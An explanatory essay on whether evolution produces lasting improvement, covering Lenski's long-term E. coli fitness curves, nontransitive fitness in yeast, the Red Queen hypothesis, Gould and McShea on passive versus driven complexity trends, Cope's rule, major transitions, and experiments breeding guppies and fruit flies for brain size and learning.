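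Does the improvement ever stop? Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, compared two curves that the team had fitted to the first 50,000 generations, where w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations:

w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4431)

w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

On the first curve, fitness approaches a ceiling of about 1.70. The second is a power law, on which fitness rises ever more slowly but has no ceiling. Each doubling of time adds about 7 percent to fitness, so the bacteria would have a fitness of about 2.25 after a million generations. Condorcet distinguished the same two possibilities for the length of human life.

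The two curves look alike for the early generations but diverge later, so the team ran more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the curve with a ceiling predicted a gain of 1.3 percent and the power law predicted 3.9 percent. The bacteria gained 5.1 percent, and all nine populations improved. Lenski and colleagues conclude that adaptation can continue for a very long time, and perhaps without limit, even in a constant environment. The evidence that it can continue for a very long time is strong, but a curve can't establish that there is no limit, because the data would look much the same if the limit were far above the current values.

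Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, checked whether the result depends on how fitness is measured. Lenski's team divides the evolved strain's growth by the ancestor's. Fink and Manhart also tried subtracting the ancestor's growth from the evolved strain's over a whole daily cycle. The two methods can rank strains differently. Suppose one evolved strain doubles six times while the ancestor doubles four times, and another doubles four times while the ancestor doubles 2.5 times. The first strain is fitter by subtraction (2 doublings against 1.5), but the second is fitter by division (1.6 against 1.5).

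Fink and Manhart recalculated fitness from 922 of the original competitions between evolved populations and the ancestor. The power law fitted slightly better than the curve with a ceiling under both measures. Under the division measure, it accounted for 70.1 percent of the variation, compared with 68.2 percent. The long upward trend therefore holds under either measure, but the two measures ranked the populations differently at almost every time point and gave different results for which was fittest overall. One reason is that evolved populations get less growth out of the same food, which cuts short the ancestor's growth when the two share a flask. Fink and Manhart also constructed a hypothetical experiment in which fitness levels off under one measure and keeps rising under the other, so each claim of endless improvement needs to be checked under both.

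The improvement is also specific to the routine in which the organisms evolved. Tarkington, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental evolution of yeast reveals trade-offs between early and late stationary phase*, grew yeast in cycles that differed only in how long the cells went without food before the next transfer. About 70 percent of the successful clones from cultures with no period of starvation had mutations in one growth-signaling pathway, compared with about 6 percent of those from cultures with two days of starvation. Surviving starvation also involved at least two abilities, because mutations that helped cells through the first few days tended to make them do worse later on.

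### Yeast that lost to its ancestor

In these experiments each winner beat the type before it, but this does not guarantee that the last winner in a long series could beat the organism at the start. In rock-paper-scissors, paper beats rock and scissors beat paper, but rock beats scissors. Height is different, because if Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carl, Ann must be taller than Carl.

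Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, found a case of this kind within a single line of descent. From frozen samples of a yeast population that had evolved for 1,000 generations in a sugar-rich broth, they took a clone from the start, one from generation 335 and one from generation 1,000. The middle clone was 3.8 percent fitter than the ancestor, and the late clone was 1.2 percent fitter than the middle one. The late clone should therefore have beaten the ancestor by about 5 percent, but it often lost.

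The ancestor carried a virus that made its host secrete a toxin and also made the host immune to it. By generation 335 the yeast no longer produced the toxin but was still immune. By generation 1,000 it had lost the immunity as well, which did no harm because none of its neighbors made the toxin any more. When the researchers put a late clone back with the ancestor, the toxin killed it, unless the clone started out common enough that there were too few toxin producers to stop it. In that case, the clone won. To check the explanation, the researchers removed the virus from the ancestor. The late clone then won by 4.3 percent from any starting proportion, which showed that its other mutations had improved it.

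The virus lost the toxin because of competition inside the yeast cells. Each cell holds about a hundred virus particles, and mutants that could no longer make working toxin displaced the particles that could. Buskirk and colleagues showed this by putting both kinds in the same cell and growing new cultures from single cells seven times over, which left the yeast cells little chance to compete with one another. Every culture lost the ability to kill, and the yeast gained no measurable benefit. Competition among viruses had therefore removed the yeast's ability to kill even while selection among yeast cells was improving the yeast.

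Among 142 populations descended from the same ancestor, about half had lost or weakened their ability to kill by generation 1,000, and about a tenth had lost both killing and immunity. None regained either ability. But the researchers demonstrated a full reversal, with a descendant losing to its own ancestor, in only one population, and they knew of no other sound example along a line of descent. They argue that an earlier reported example probably compared lineages that were alive at the same time.

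Other evidence suggests that such reversals are unusual in simple laboratory conditions. Lenski and colleagues cite hundreds of competitions among samples from one of the *E. coli* populations, which showed no significant departure from a straightforward ranking. In *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates* (2025), Khristich, Ghosh and colleagues pooled about 300 strains of wild yeast and let them compete for up to 720 generations. The strains that lasted to the end always came from the top 5 percent in initial fitness. However, the team had excluded strains with killer viruses, so the experiment couldn't have repeated the reversal that Buskirk's group found. A strain's fitness also varied greatly between growth media, so early success predicted later success only within the same medium.

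### The Red Queen

According to *Host–parasite coevolution*, Fisher thought that evolutionary changes in other organisms probably worsen a species' environment more than changes in climate do. In 1973 the American biologist Leigh Van Valen reached a similar view from fossils. He plotted how long groups of related species had survived and found what he called a law of constant extinction. Among organisms that live in similar ways, a group that has lasted a long time is as likely to die out in the next million years as one that has just appeared.

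Individual animals usually aren't like this, because their risk of death changes as they age. Radioactive atoms are. If N₀ groups exist at the start and each has the same constant risk k of dying out, the number left after time t is

N = N₀e^(−kt)

which gives a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic vertical scale. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) reports that this pattern is common in the fossil record both on land and in the sea. It is surprising if one expects adaptation to add up. A lineage that has been adapting for twenty million years ought to be harder to kill off than a beginner.

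Van Valen's explanation was that the competitors, predators and parasites have been adapting as well. He named it the Red Queen hypothesis after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that it takes all the running you can do to stay in the same place. In his version, which *Running with the Red Queen* summarizes, evolution is a zero-sum game in which each species' gain is a loss for others, and they must adapt in turn or die out. This process can continue without any change in climate.

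The zero-sum rule is the most doubtful part. *Eco-evolutionary Red Queen dynamics regulate biodiversity in a metabolite-driven microbial system* calls it controversial, and many biologists now use a looser version in which species keep changing in response to one another. Their traits may even swing back and forth with no overall trend. The fossil pattern doesn't prove the explanation either, because lineages would also die out at a rate unrelated to their age if most extinctions were caused by accidents that no adaptation could prepare them for. In favor of Van Valen, *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* (2024) reports that a computer model reproduces patterns like his when competition is what stops a species from expanding, whether or not the physical environment changes.

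Organisms can improve even if their risk stays constant. A gazelle may run faster than its ancestors did and still be caught just as often, because cheetahs have become faster too. Some biologists count arms races of this kind as local progress.

### Losing eyes

Selection can also remove abilities that it once built up. Biologists call this regressive evolution, and the standard example is blind cave fish, which descend from fish that could see. Eyes take energy to grow and run, and they are no use in complete darkness. Greig and Ono (2021), in *Failure to progress*, call eyes in such places a "useless and expensive liability". Selection can favor fish that spend less energy on them. Even without that saving, eyes would tend to decay, because mutations that damage them no longer put a fish at a disadvantage.

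The blind fish is worse at seeing than its sighted ancestors were but better adapted to the cave. Calling this change "regressive" doesn't mean that evolution has gone into reverse, just as it didn't when whales lost their hind legs.

The yeast viruses lost parts in a similar way. In two populations, Buskirk and colleagues found viruses that had lost most of the toxin gene and kept little more than the sequences needed for copying and packaging. Such viruses probably spread because they are shorter and take less time to copy. They still depend on proteins from a second virus in the same cell. Natural selection, which produces complex organs such as eyes, also produces simpler organisms when simplicity is an advantage.

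### Adaptations that harm the population

So far the environment has deteriorated just enough to cancel the gain from selection, but it can deteriorate more. Gardner gives the example of animals that vary in selfishness. Selfish individuals always do better than their neighbors, but everyone does worse as selfishness spreads.

Suppose that unselfish animals living among their own kind leave 1.2 offspring each. Being selfish adds 0.1, but living in a fully selfish population subtracts 0.3 from every member's total. The first selfish animal leaves 1.3 offspring, so selfishness spreads. Selfish animals leave 0.1 more than unselfish ones at every stage, but once all are selfish, each leaves only 1.0. In Kokko's equation, the gain from selection is +0.1 and the deterioration is −0.3, so the population ends up worse off by 0.2, even though Fisher's theorem holds throughout.

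If living in a fully selfish population reduces each member's offspring by 0.5 instead of 0.3, everyone has 0.8 offspring. The population shrinks by a fifth each generation and dies out unless lower numbers make it easier for the survivors to reproduce. Selection doesn't prevent this, because an unselfish animal would have only 0.7 offspring. Fiegna and Velicer (2003) reported bacteria in which cheaters, cells that benefit from their neighbors' cooperation without contributing their share, could spread and ruin their own population.

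Milder cases are common. Kokko describes how trees compete for light by growing taller than one another. Once they are all tall, the forest gets no more sunlight than a low mat of plants would, but each tree has put energy into its trunk that could have gone into seeds. Farmers have increased yields by breeding shorter crops, which competition between individual plants would have eliminated. Migrating birds may race each other to the best breeding sites, although the average site would be just as good if they all arrived later and in better condition.

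Males competing for mates can do the same kind of damage. A stag with bigger antlers may win more matings, but stags as a group can't father more calves than the females bear. Among bovids, the family that includes cattle and antelopes, large horns appear to raise the risk of extinction. But competition between males can also remove harmful genes from the population, which helps females too. Kokko reports that an analysis of many laboratory experiments found both benefits and harms from sexual selection, and that the evidence for benefits was weaker when researchers had measured something closer to the population's overall reproduction.

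### Which improvements last

These cases differ in whether an advantage lasts once every competitor has it. A thick coat keeps a bear warm even if every other bear has one, but a tall tree gets more light only while its neighbors are shorter. Kokko applies much the same distinction to recovery from disaster. After drought or hunting has reduced a population, animals that forage better or turn food into offspring more efficiently will probably recover faster than their ancestors would have. Longer trunks and bigger antlers don't help in this way. The distinction also applies to other kinds of competition, including any among AI systems, where the systems that win customers might not be the ones that do the work well.

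Both kinds of advantage spread in the same way. Individuals with the thick coat or the tall trunk left more descendants than those without it. Selection therefore reliably improves organisms' success against their current rivals in their current surroundings. It improves them at a task, such as keeping warm, hearing under water or living on scarce glucose, when doing the task well brings that success. The improvement can continue for tens of thousands of generations if the ability remains an advantage. An ability that is no longer an advantage, such as sight in a fish living in a dark cave, can disappear.

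## Does the history of life run in one direction?

For most of the history of life, every living thing was a single cell. Now there are also oak trees, octopuses and people. Natural selection explains how each came to fit its way of living. But selection builds eyes in one lineage and removes them in another, so it isn't obvious why the most complex organisms became so much more complex over time. In his book *Full House* (1996), the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that this increase would have happened without any general push toward complexity.

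### Gould's wall

Gould compared the history of life to a drunk leaving a bar, who staggers left and right at random between the bar's wall on his left and a gutter on his right. The wall stops him on one side and nothing stops him on the other, so he eventually falls into the gutter even though he has no preference for that side.

An organism needs some minimum complexity to live, and the first organisms can't have been far above it. Their descendants had almost no room to become simpler, so if complexity changed at all, some of them had to become more complex. Darwin had noticed this by 1837. He wrote in a notebook that "the simplest cannot help becoming more complicated" (quoted in the philosopher Timothy Shanahan's *Is Evolution Progressive?*, 2009).

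A small model shows the effect. Suppose every lineage starts with a complexity of 0. At each step it moves up or down by 1 with equal chance, and it stays put when a step would take it below 0. After four steps, the lineages are spread out like this:

| Complexity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of lineages | 6/16 | 4/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

The average is (4×1 + 4×2 + 1×3 + 1×4) / 16, or about 1.19, and the highest value has risen from 0 to 4. Yet 0 is still the most common value, and any lineage above 0 was always as likely to fall as to rise. After 100 steps the average is about 7.5.

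Bacteria are the lineages at 0 in Gould's argument. In *The Pattern of Life's History* (1995), Gould pointed out that single-celled creatures were the only life on Earth for five-sixths of the history of life. He proposed that life's "modal complexity", meaning the most common level of complexity, has never changed.

Bacteria are by far the most common form of life by number of individuals, but not by mass. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated in 2018 that plants contain about 450 billion tons of carbon and bacteria only about 70 billion. Chance also doesn't explain the whole pattern. After 100 steps of the model, 8.0 percent of lineages are at 0, the simplest form, barely more than the 7.8 percent at 1 and the 7.8 percent at 2. The enormous number of bacteria today therefore probably has another cause, such as small, simple organisms doing well in a great many places. This still fits Gould's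 view that life has no general upward drive.

Gould had earlier conceded less. The journalist Robert Wright, one of his opponents, recounts in *The Accidental Creationist* (Beliefnet, 2002) that in 1989 Gould would not accept that complexity had tended to grow at all. By 1996 he accepted that the most complex species had become more complex, and that average complexity might have risen too. He denied that this was progress, because he thought the growth was random. After that, the dispute was largely about what had caused the rise.

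### Passive and driven trends

In 1994 the American biologist Daniel McShea named the two explanations. In a passive trend, the average rises because lineages spread randomly away from a lower limit, without any general push upward. In a driven trend, the average rises because most lineages are pushed the same way. *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution* (McShea 1996) illustrates both with a computer model. A group begins as one lineage, and at each step every lineage may become more or less complex, split in two or die out, each with a fixed probability. The average rises if increases in complexity are more likely than decreases, which makes the trend driven. It also rises if the two are equally likely but complexity has a lower limit, which makes the trend passive.

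Whether a trend is driven or passive affects what is likely to come next. In a driven trend, whatever pushed earlier lineages toward greater complexity will probably push later ones too, as long as conditions stay the same. In a passive trend, a lineage far above the minimum complexity is as likely to lose complexity in its next change as to gain it, so the descendants of the most complex organisms may well be simpler.

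McShea offered three tests for distinguishing driven trends from passive ones. One tracks the minimum complexity in a group as it diversifies. If the minimum rises, the trend is probably driven, because a passive trend leaves some lineages near the lower limit of complexity. A stable minimum is inconclusive, since a weak tendency toward greater complexity can also leave a few simple lineages there.

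Another test is to examine subclades, or branches of the group, that are well away from the floor. If a lineage in the small model has reached 4 and branches for four more steps, its descendants end up at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 in the proportions 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, spread symmetrically around 4. The group as a whole is lopsided, with many lineages near 0 and a thin tail above. If a branch far from the floor is lopsided in the same way, the floor can't be the reason, and a driven trend becomes more likely.

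The most direct test compares ancestors with their descendants and counts increases and decreases in a trait. If the trend is driven, increases should clearly outnumber decreases. But paleontologists can rarely tell which fossil species descended from which, so they usually compare earlier and later members of the same group.

Horses show what goes wrong without such tests. Museums and textbooks used to line up fossils from a small ancestor 55 million years ago to the modern horse. But for the first 35 million years, horses stayed between about 10 and 50 kilograms, with no significant change in size. After that, some branches grew, some stayed much the same and some shrank. The only surviving genus, *Equus*, happens to be large. If the dwarfed *Nannippus* had survived instead, museums and textbooks would not have used horses to illustrate growth.

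Mammals as a whole seem to be a passive case. The smallest weigh about 2 grams, and a much smaller one would lose heat too quickly to survive. Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, attributes the rise in mammals' average size to spread away from a lower limit. The most common size today is only about 100 grams, even though mammals include elephants and sperm whales.

### Bigger animals in the sea

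The largest test of this kind concerns Cope's rule, a nineteenth-century generalization that animal lineages tend to evolve toward larger size. *Cope's Rule In The Evolution Of Marine Animals* (Heim, Knope and colleagues, 2015) estimated the body volumes of 17,208 genera, or groups of closely related species, from the past 542 million years. Average volume increased 150-fold, which makes an animal about 5.3 times as long. Stanford News' *Animals tend to evolve toward larger sizes over time, Stanford study finds* (2015) compares this to the difference between a two-inch sea urchin and one nearly a foot long. The largest volume increased more than 100,000-fold, while the smallest fell by less than a factor of ten.

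McShea's test of the minimum can't decide this case, because the minimum went down. The team used simulations instead. Their earlier conference paper, *A Driven Trend Toward Larger Size in the Evolution of Marine Animals* (2014), compared three models. In the first, descendants were equally likely to be larger or smaller than their ancestors, with no limits on size. The second added a lower limit, as in Gould's argument. In the third, descendants were more likely to be larger. Only this biased model fitted the rises in average and maximum size well.

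In the published article, the bias has a different source. Most of the increase happened because classes whose animals were already large early on later split into more genera than classes of small animals did. This can raise the average size without the animals in any genus getting bigger. Suppose there are 90 genera with a volume of 1 cubic centimeter and 10 with a volume of 100. The average is 10.9. If the 10 large genera split into 90 of the same volume, the average rises to 50.5.

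Jablonski notes that McShea's definition of a driven trend excludes this kind of sorting among groups, while Jablonski's own broader term, "active trend", includes it. The distinction affects what we can predict. We could expect a typical marine lineage to keep growing if most lineages had been growing, but not if the trend came from a difference in how often large and small groups split.

It's also uncertain whether size itself was the cause. Mix (2022), in *Distinguishing Biological Trends from Adaptation*, warns that organisms with a trait can spread without the trait having helped them, and that a large trend needn't mean strong selection. Jonathan Payne's team suggests that larger animals could move faster, burrow deeper and catch larger prey, but Payne said they did not completely understand why the large classes had diversified more.

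Steve Wang, the statistician who designed one of the tests, concluded in Swarthmore College's *Life in the Sea Is Getting Bigger All the Time* that Gould "was wrong, at least for body size". Random drift away from a lower size limit does not explain the marine evidence. But the result doesn't show that growth is a general rule. In Jablonski's sample of 191 genera of clams and snails from the Late Cretaceous, both the upper and lower limits of the size range rose in 25 to 30 percent of genera, both fell in a similar share, and the range widened in both directions in another 25 to 30 percent. Birds and insects don't follow Cope's rule, and Payne acknowledges in The Christian Science Monitor's *When it comes to evolution, bigger really is better* that it may apply mainly to marine animals.

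### More kinds of legs

Complexity is harder to measure than size, but biologists can measure both in crustaceans. Crustacean bodies are made of repeated segments, many with a pair of limbs. In some species the limbs are nearly all alike, but a lobster has antennae, mouthparts, claws, walking legs and swimming paddles, all of them modified limbs.

In *Increasing morphological complexity in multiple parallel lineages of the Crustacea*, Adamowicz, Purvis and Wills (2008) measured how much the limbs differed from one another in 66 orders of crustaceans and found a clear rise over time. They then paired extinct groups from the Paleozoic, which ended about 252 million years ago, with living relatives. The living group was more complex in 10 or 11 of the 12 pairs, depending on the measure. If increases and decreases had been equally likely, at least 10 increases would occur about 2 percent of the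 time, and at least 11 about 0.3 percent.

This comes close to a test of ancestors against descendants, and it supports a driven trend. A change in the mixture of groups, which accounts for most of the growth in marine body size, can't explain this result because it would not make each separate branch more complex. Sorting among groups still contributed something. Newly appearing orders tended to have more kinds of limbs than the average of their time, while those dying out tended to have more repetitive limbs.

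In Science 2.0's *Increased Complexity*, Sarah Adamowicz limited the claim to animals with repeated body units and pointed out that bacteria are among the most successful living things. Crustaceans have lost or fused parts such as limb segments and spines more often than they have gained them, though many traits changed in the opposite direction. A crustacean can therefore have fewer parts than its ancestors but more kinds of limbs, so whether it has become more complex depends on whether we count parts or kinds of limbs.

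### What counts as complex?

McShea deliberately defines complexity narrowly, as the number of different kinds of parts or interactions in a system. He distinguishes four types. The first two are the number of kinds of parts at a single scale, such as cells or limbs, and the number of independent interactions among them. The other two count levels, either of parts nested inside wholes, as cells are in organs, or of causes that set off other causes, as orders pass down an army's chain of command.

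An organism can rank high on one of the four types of complexity and low on another. A trilobite, one of the extinct hard-shelled animals common in early seas, might have fewer parts than a human but more interactions among them. McShea therefore thinks there is no answer to which is more complex overall, just as there is no answer to whether a balloon is larger than a cannonball if it has more volume but less mass.

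On this definition, a wrecked car is as complex as a working one. Many people will think that misses the point, since organisms impress us because they work. McShea has a strong reply. If researchers define complexity by the abilities of systems they already admire, humans will rank near the top regardless of the fossil evidence. And if they build usefulness into the definition, they can't investigate whether complex organisms are more useful, cleverer or longer-lasting than simple ones.

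The amount of DNA an animal has is not a good measure of its complexity. The South American lungfish has about thirty times as much DNA as a human. Complicated instructions can also produce a simple result. McShea's example is mayonnaise, which is hard to make but the same all the way through. The number of cell types is a more promising measure, and the highest count has risen since animals first appeared. But biologists have studied vertebrates, especially humans, much more closely than other animals, so they have probably distinguished more of our cell types.

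The evidence McShea reviewed in 1996 was mixed. Among free-living aquatic arthropods, the group that includes crustaceans, the number of kinds of legs rose for about half of their history and then leveled off. The minimum number also rose for a while, which suggests a driven trend. Mammals have much more varied vertebrae than fish, but comparisons of ancestors and descendants showed no bias toward increase, which suggests a passive trend. Sponges increasingly lived as joined colonies, while corals did so less. McShea called his conclusion an "emphatic agnosticism". The crustacean study later added strong evidence for one side, but it covers only one type of complexity in one group of animals.

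McShea has since argued for an upward tendency that doesn't depend on usefulness. In 2010, he and the philosopher Robert Brandon proposed that parts that start out alike will accumulate different accidental changes and become less alike unless something prevents it. *Evolutionary Success* (2023) describes this as a tendency for diversity and complexity to increase even without selection. The idea resembles Herbert Spencer's change from uniform to varied, but drops his assumption that varied is better. If it is right, complexity could show a driven trend without benefiting the organisms. Selection might often work against this trend by removing variants whose parts no longer function together.

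### Arms races and evolvability

In *Human chauvinism* (1997), his review of *Full House*, the British biologist Richard Dawkins argued that Gould had measured the wrong thing. He proposed to call evolution progressive when a lineage accumulates features that work together for its way of life, rather than defining progress by complexity, intelligence or resemblance to humans. An eye with a lens, an iris and a retina takes many steps to evolve, and most of them have to improve on the one before. Dawkins held that anyone who accepts that selection built the eye also accepts progress in this sense.

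Such a long run of improvements needs a selection pressure that stays the same for a long time. Dawkins argued that arms races, such as the one between cheetahs and gazelles, provide it because each side's improvements select for improvements in the other. He and John Krebs had pointed out in 1979 that the pressure on the two sides isn't equal. A rabbit that loses the race to a fox dies, while a fox that loses misses a meal, so selection for speed should be stronger on rabbits.

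Fossils provide evidence of arms races between predators and prey. The biologist Geerat Vermeij described how many marine snails evolved thicker, better-defended shells as shell-crushing crabs and fish became more common. Jablonski likewise writes of several episodes in the fossil record that look like large-scale responses to increased predation. But arms races end, because at some point the burden of a heavier shell outweighs the added protection. A mass extinction can also kill off both sides and leave other animals to start again. This would produce a series of separate increases, each with its own starting point, rather than one continuous increase through the history of life.

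Dawkins saw something more lasting in evolvability, the capacity of a lineage to produce new variants that selection can use. He came to the idea partly through a computer program that drew branching figures from a handful of "genes" and let him breed from the ones he liked. When he added genes that repeated the figure in segments or mirrored it, he could breed shapes that the earlier program could not produce. Segmentation may likewise have made new body forms possible in animals. An embryo that has instructions for building one segment can build ten by repeating them, and a mutation can then turn one pair of legs into claws and leave the others for walking. Dawkins counted segmentation, sex and many-celled bodies among the inventions that permanently changed evolution itself.

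Natural selection can't favor a trait for its usefulness to distant descendants. Segmentation has to spread for some immediate reason, and lineages that have it may then split more often or last longer than those that don't. This is selection among lineages, an idea that brings Dawkins surprisingly close to Gould. As Max Dresow recounts, the paleontologist Steven Stanley argued in 1975 that species that survive long and split often will leave more descendant species, much as fit animals leave more offspring, and Gould later made this central to his theory. It is hard to test whether evolvability has increased in this way, because many of the supposed inventions happened only once or a few times.

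### Major transitions

Even if most lineages have no upward tendency, a few events might have permanently raised the level of life. In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight major transitions, beginning with self-copying molecules coming together in compartments. Separate copying molecules then joined into chromosomes, and DNA and proteins took over jobs that RNA had once done alone. Later, cells with a nucleus appeared, then sexual reproduction, then animals, plants and fungi. The list ends with colonies that have non-breeding members, such as those of ants, and human societies with language, though some writers would now add AI.

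In several of these transitions, things that once reproduced on their own came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria. They have since lost most of their ancestors' genes or transferred them to the cell's nucleus, so they could not go back to living alone. This makes the change one-way, unlike an increase in body size or leg length. But some transitions can be reversed. Baker's yeast, for example, is a single-celled fungus with many-celled ancestors.

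Maynard Smith and Szathmáry wrote that there was no theoretical reason to expect lineages in general to become more complex, and no evidence that they do, although people often cite their list of major transitions as proof that evolution progresses. They were explaining why some lineages had become more complex, and they looked for the answer in new ways of storing and passing on information.

McShea objects that the items on the list have no single feature in common. Nesting, in which old individuals become parts of new ones, describes the early steps and insect colonies, but not sex or language. He suspects that what the items share is closeness to humans. Yet he accepts that the number of nested levels rose from simple cells to cells with a nucleus to many-celled bodies. This is probably the best evidence of direction in the history of life as a whole. The rise is in the maximum number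 of levels, however. Bacteria are still everywhere, and the only ones that became part of this sequence were those captured by other cells, such as the ancestors of mitochondria.

### A law of increasing function?

In 2023 Michael Wong, Robert Hazen and colleagues proposed a law of nature that would apply to life, minerals and stars alike. It uses a quantity called functional information. Choose a function, such as gripping a particular molecule, and a level of performance E. Let F(E) be the fraction of all possible arrangements that perform at least that well. The functional information is then

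I(E) = −log₂ F(E)

If one RNA strand in a thousand can bind the molecule weakly, weak binding requires about 10 bits of functional information. If only one in a million can bind it tightly, tight binding requires about 20. Wong and colleagues propose that a system's functional information will increase if many different arrangements of the system undergo selection for one or more functions. For a mineral, the function may simply be to persist. The number of mineral species has grown from perhaps twenty in the dust that formed the solar system to about 6,000 on Earth today.

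The biologist Meredith Root-Bernstein objected in the same journal in 2024 that evolution is neither driven by increasing information and complexity nor heading toward them. Other critics doubt that the law can be tested, because nobody can calculate functional information for a whole cell or animal. The calculation would require knowing how well every possible arrangement of its parts would perform.

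The law is also less surprising than it sounds, because it applies only if there is selection for a function, and it then predicts that the function will improve, which is close to what selection means. It doesn't guarantee that anything keeps improving once conditions change. In blind cave fish, functional information for seeing has fallen, while it may have risen for finding food by touch and smell. To combine these into a single rising total, someone would have to decide which functions count and how much each is worth.

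### Where Dawkins and Gould disagreed

Gould considered progress a noxious idea that biologists should give up, while Dawkins considered it one of the most important and inevitable features of evolution. They reviewed each other's books in the journal *Evolution* in 1997, an exchange Sterelny discusses in *Dawkins Vs. Gould*. In *Methodological and Contextual Factors in the Dawkins/Gould Dispute Over Evolutionary Progress*, Shanahan argues that evidence can't settle the dispute, because the two men disagree about how to interpret it. He distinguishes between their conclusions, their methods, and the historical and social circumstances behind them.

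Gould and Dawkins agreed on many of the facts, including that bacteria still flourish, that selection built the eye, and that mass extinctions have cut successful lineages short. But Gould looked at the whole range of living things and saw that the most common forms had stayed the same, while Dawkins followed individual lineages and saw adaptations accumulate. These observations are compatible, since rabbits and foxes can both get faster over millions of years even though most living things are still bacteria.

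Some of the disagreement between Gould and Dawkins was factual. They differed on how important adaptation is compared with chance and the limits of body plans, which affects how long a run of improvements usually lasts. Jablonski cites work suggesting that sustained trends are scarce in the fossil record overall, which gives Gould some support. Dawkins also made the factual claim that certain inventions permanently widened what evolution could produce. This is plausible for chromosomes and many-celled bodies, but biologists have only one history of life to check it against.

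Gould said that learning Marxism from his father may have disposed him toward theories of sudden change, but that this had nothing to do with whether those theories were true. Likewise, any social influences on his dislike of the idea of progress, or on Dawkins's attachment to adaptation, have no bearing on whether their views are correct.

Shanahan titled a 2001 reply to critics *Evolution is Opportunistic, Not Directional*, but in *Evolutionary Progress* he concluded that a moderate form of evolutionary progress fits the history of life and can meet scientific standards. These views are consistent if "moderate" means that lineages improve by stated standards and for limited periods. Dawkins's definition allows for progress of this kind. Under it, a tapeworm lineage makes progress by evolving better hooks and a skin that absorbs more food, just as a hawk lineage does by evolving sharper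 sight. Each gets better at its own way of life, and the definition gives no basis for ranking the hawk above the tapeworm.

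## Is intelligence a general improvement or one adaptation among many?

People who rank humans above hawks and tapeworms usually do so because humans are more intelligent. A tapeworm's hooks do little except grip a gut wall, whereas an intelligent animal can use the same brain to deal with food, predators, rivals and weather. If intelligence helps almost everywhere, a lineage that gains it may have improved in general, rather than only become better suited to its own way of life. But brains use a lot of energy, and most animals survive with small ones.

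### What biologists measure

Biologists have no agreed definition of intelligence. Gogola, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *NSF Workshop Report*, adopt the definition of AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Nobody can test an animal in more than a few environments, so researchers use narrower measures, such as how fast it learns, how flexibly it solves problems and how large its brain is for its body.

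In a typical learning test, an animal learns which of two colors hides food. The experimenter then switches the colors and counts how many tries the animal needs before it changes its choice. The result depends on hunger, fear and eyesight as well as learning ability. Doing better on the test isn't always an advantage. *The quick are the dead* reports that pheasants that were slow to reverse a learned association survived longer in the wild.

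Researchers test problem solving with puzzle boxes and tools, which favor some bodies over others. Ferrets don't use their paws for complicated handling, so a ferret may fail to open a latch even if it understands how the latch works. In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Barton and Barrett (2025) argue that the problem goes deeper, because thinking can't be separated from sensing and moving. They also argue that psychologists mostly look in other species for abilities that humans are known to have. They note that researchers call crows "feathered apes" but nobody calls humans wingless crows. In their view, treating humans as the standard in this way brings back the old scale of nature without anyone having argued for it.

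Brain size is easier to measure but harder to interpret. An elephant's brain weighs 4.5 to 5 kilograms, three to four times as much as a human's, according to *The elephant brain in numbers*. Large bodies tend to have large brains, so the psychologist Harry Jerison compared each species' brain with the size expected for a mammal of its weight. With both masses in grams, his encephalization quotient is

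EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

A 65-kilogram person with a brain of 1,350 grams scores about 7. A 5-ton elephant with a brain of 4,600 grams scores about 1.3, roughly the same as a squirrel.

The quotient puts humans first, which is partly why people like it, but it ranks other species unreliably. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* reports that capuchin monkeys score higher than gorillas, although gorillas do better on cognitive tests. The quotient also depends on body weight, so if a species shrank to half its weight and kept the same brain, its quotient would rise by 59 percent. And it ignores how densely neurons are packed. *Bird brains* reports that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size, which may help explain how ravens can match great apes on some tests.

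### Breeding for brains

Comparisons between species can't easily show what a larger brain does, because species differ in many other ways. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues therefore bred guppies, small tropical fish, for brain size. They could weigh a brain only after killing the fish, so they let each pair produce at least two clutches before weighing the parents' brains. They then bred from the offspring of pairs whose brains were unusually large or small for their body length. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes the experiment, which began with three separate stocks of 75 pairs and produced three large-brained and three small-brained lines.

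After two generations, the two kinds of fish differed in brain size by about 9 percent. Large-brained females did better at a task in which they had to tell two symbols from four to find food. But large-brained fish had smaller guts, especially the males, and produced 19 percent fewer offspring.

Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the test showed better learning, and the team defended its interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013). Later results were mixed. *A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) found that large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female faster. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* found that brain size did not predict how 96 females from the seventh generation learned in a series of reversal tests. So a larger brain helps guppies with some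 tasks, but perhaps not with learning in general.

Large-brained guppies also survived better when housed with predators, so whether a larger brain is an overall advantage depends on where they live. Guppies that produce 19 percent fewer young leave as many descendants as others only if each of their young is about 23 percent more likely to survive and breed. A larger brain might improve their chances that much in a stream full of predators, but probably not in a safe pond.

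Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki selected fruit flies directly for learning. They offered the flies orange and pineapple jellies to lay eggs on, one of which they had made bitter with quinine. A few hours later they offered both jellies without quinine and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the one that had not been bitter. They switched the bitter fruit between generations, so a fixed preference for either fruit would not help. After about 15 generations the flies were clearly better at avoiding the jelly that had been bitter, and they also did better with jellies that were new to them.

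In 2003 Mery and Kawecki reported that when food was scarce, the larvae of flies selected for better learning competed less well than the larvae of unselected flies. The larvae had no use for the improved learning in this test, so the disadvantage came from having the ability rather than from using it.

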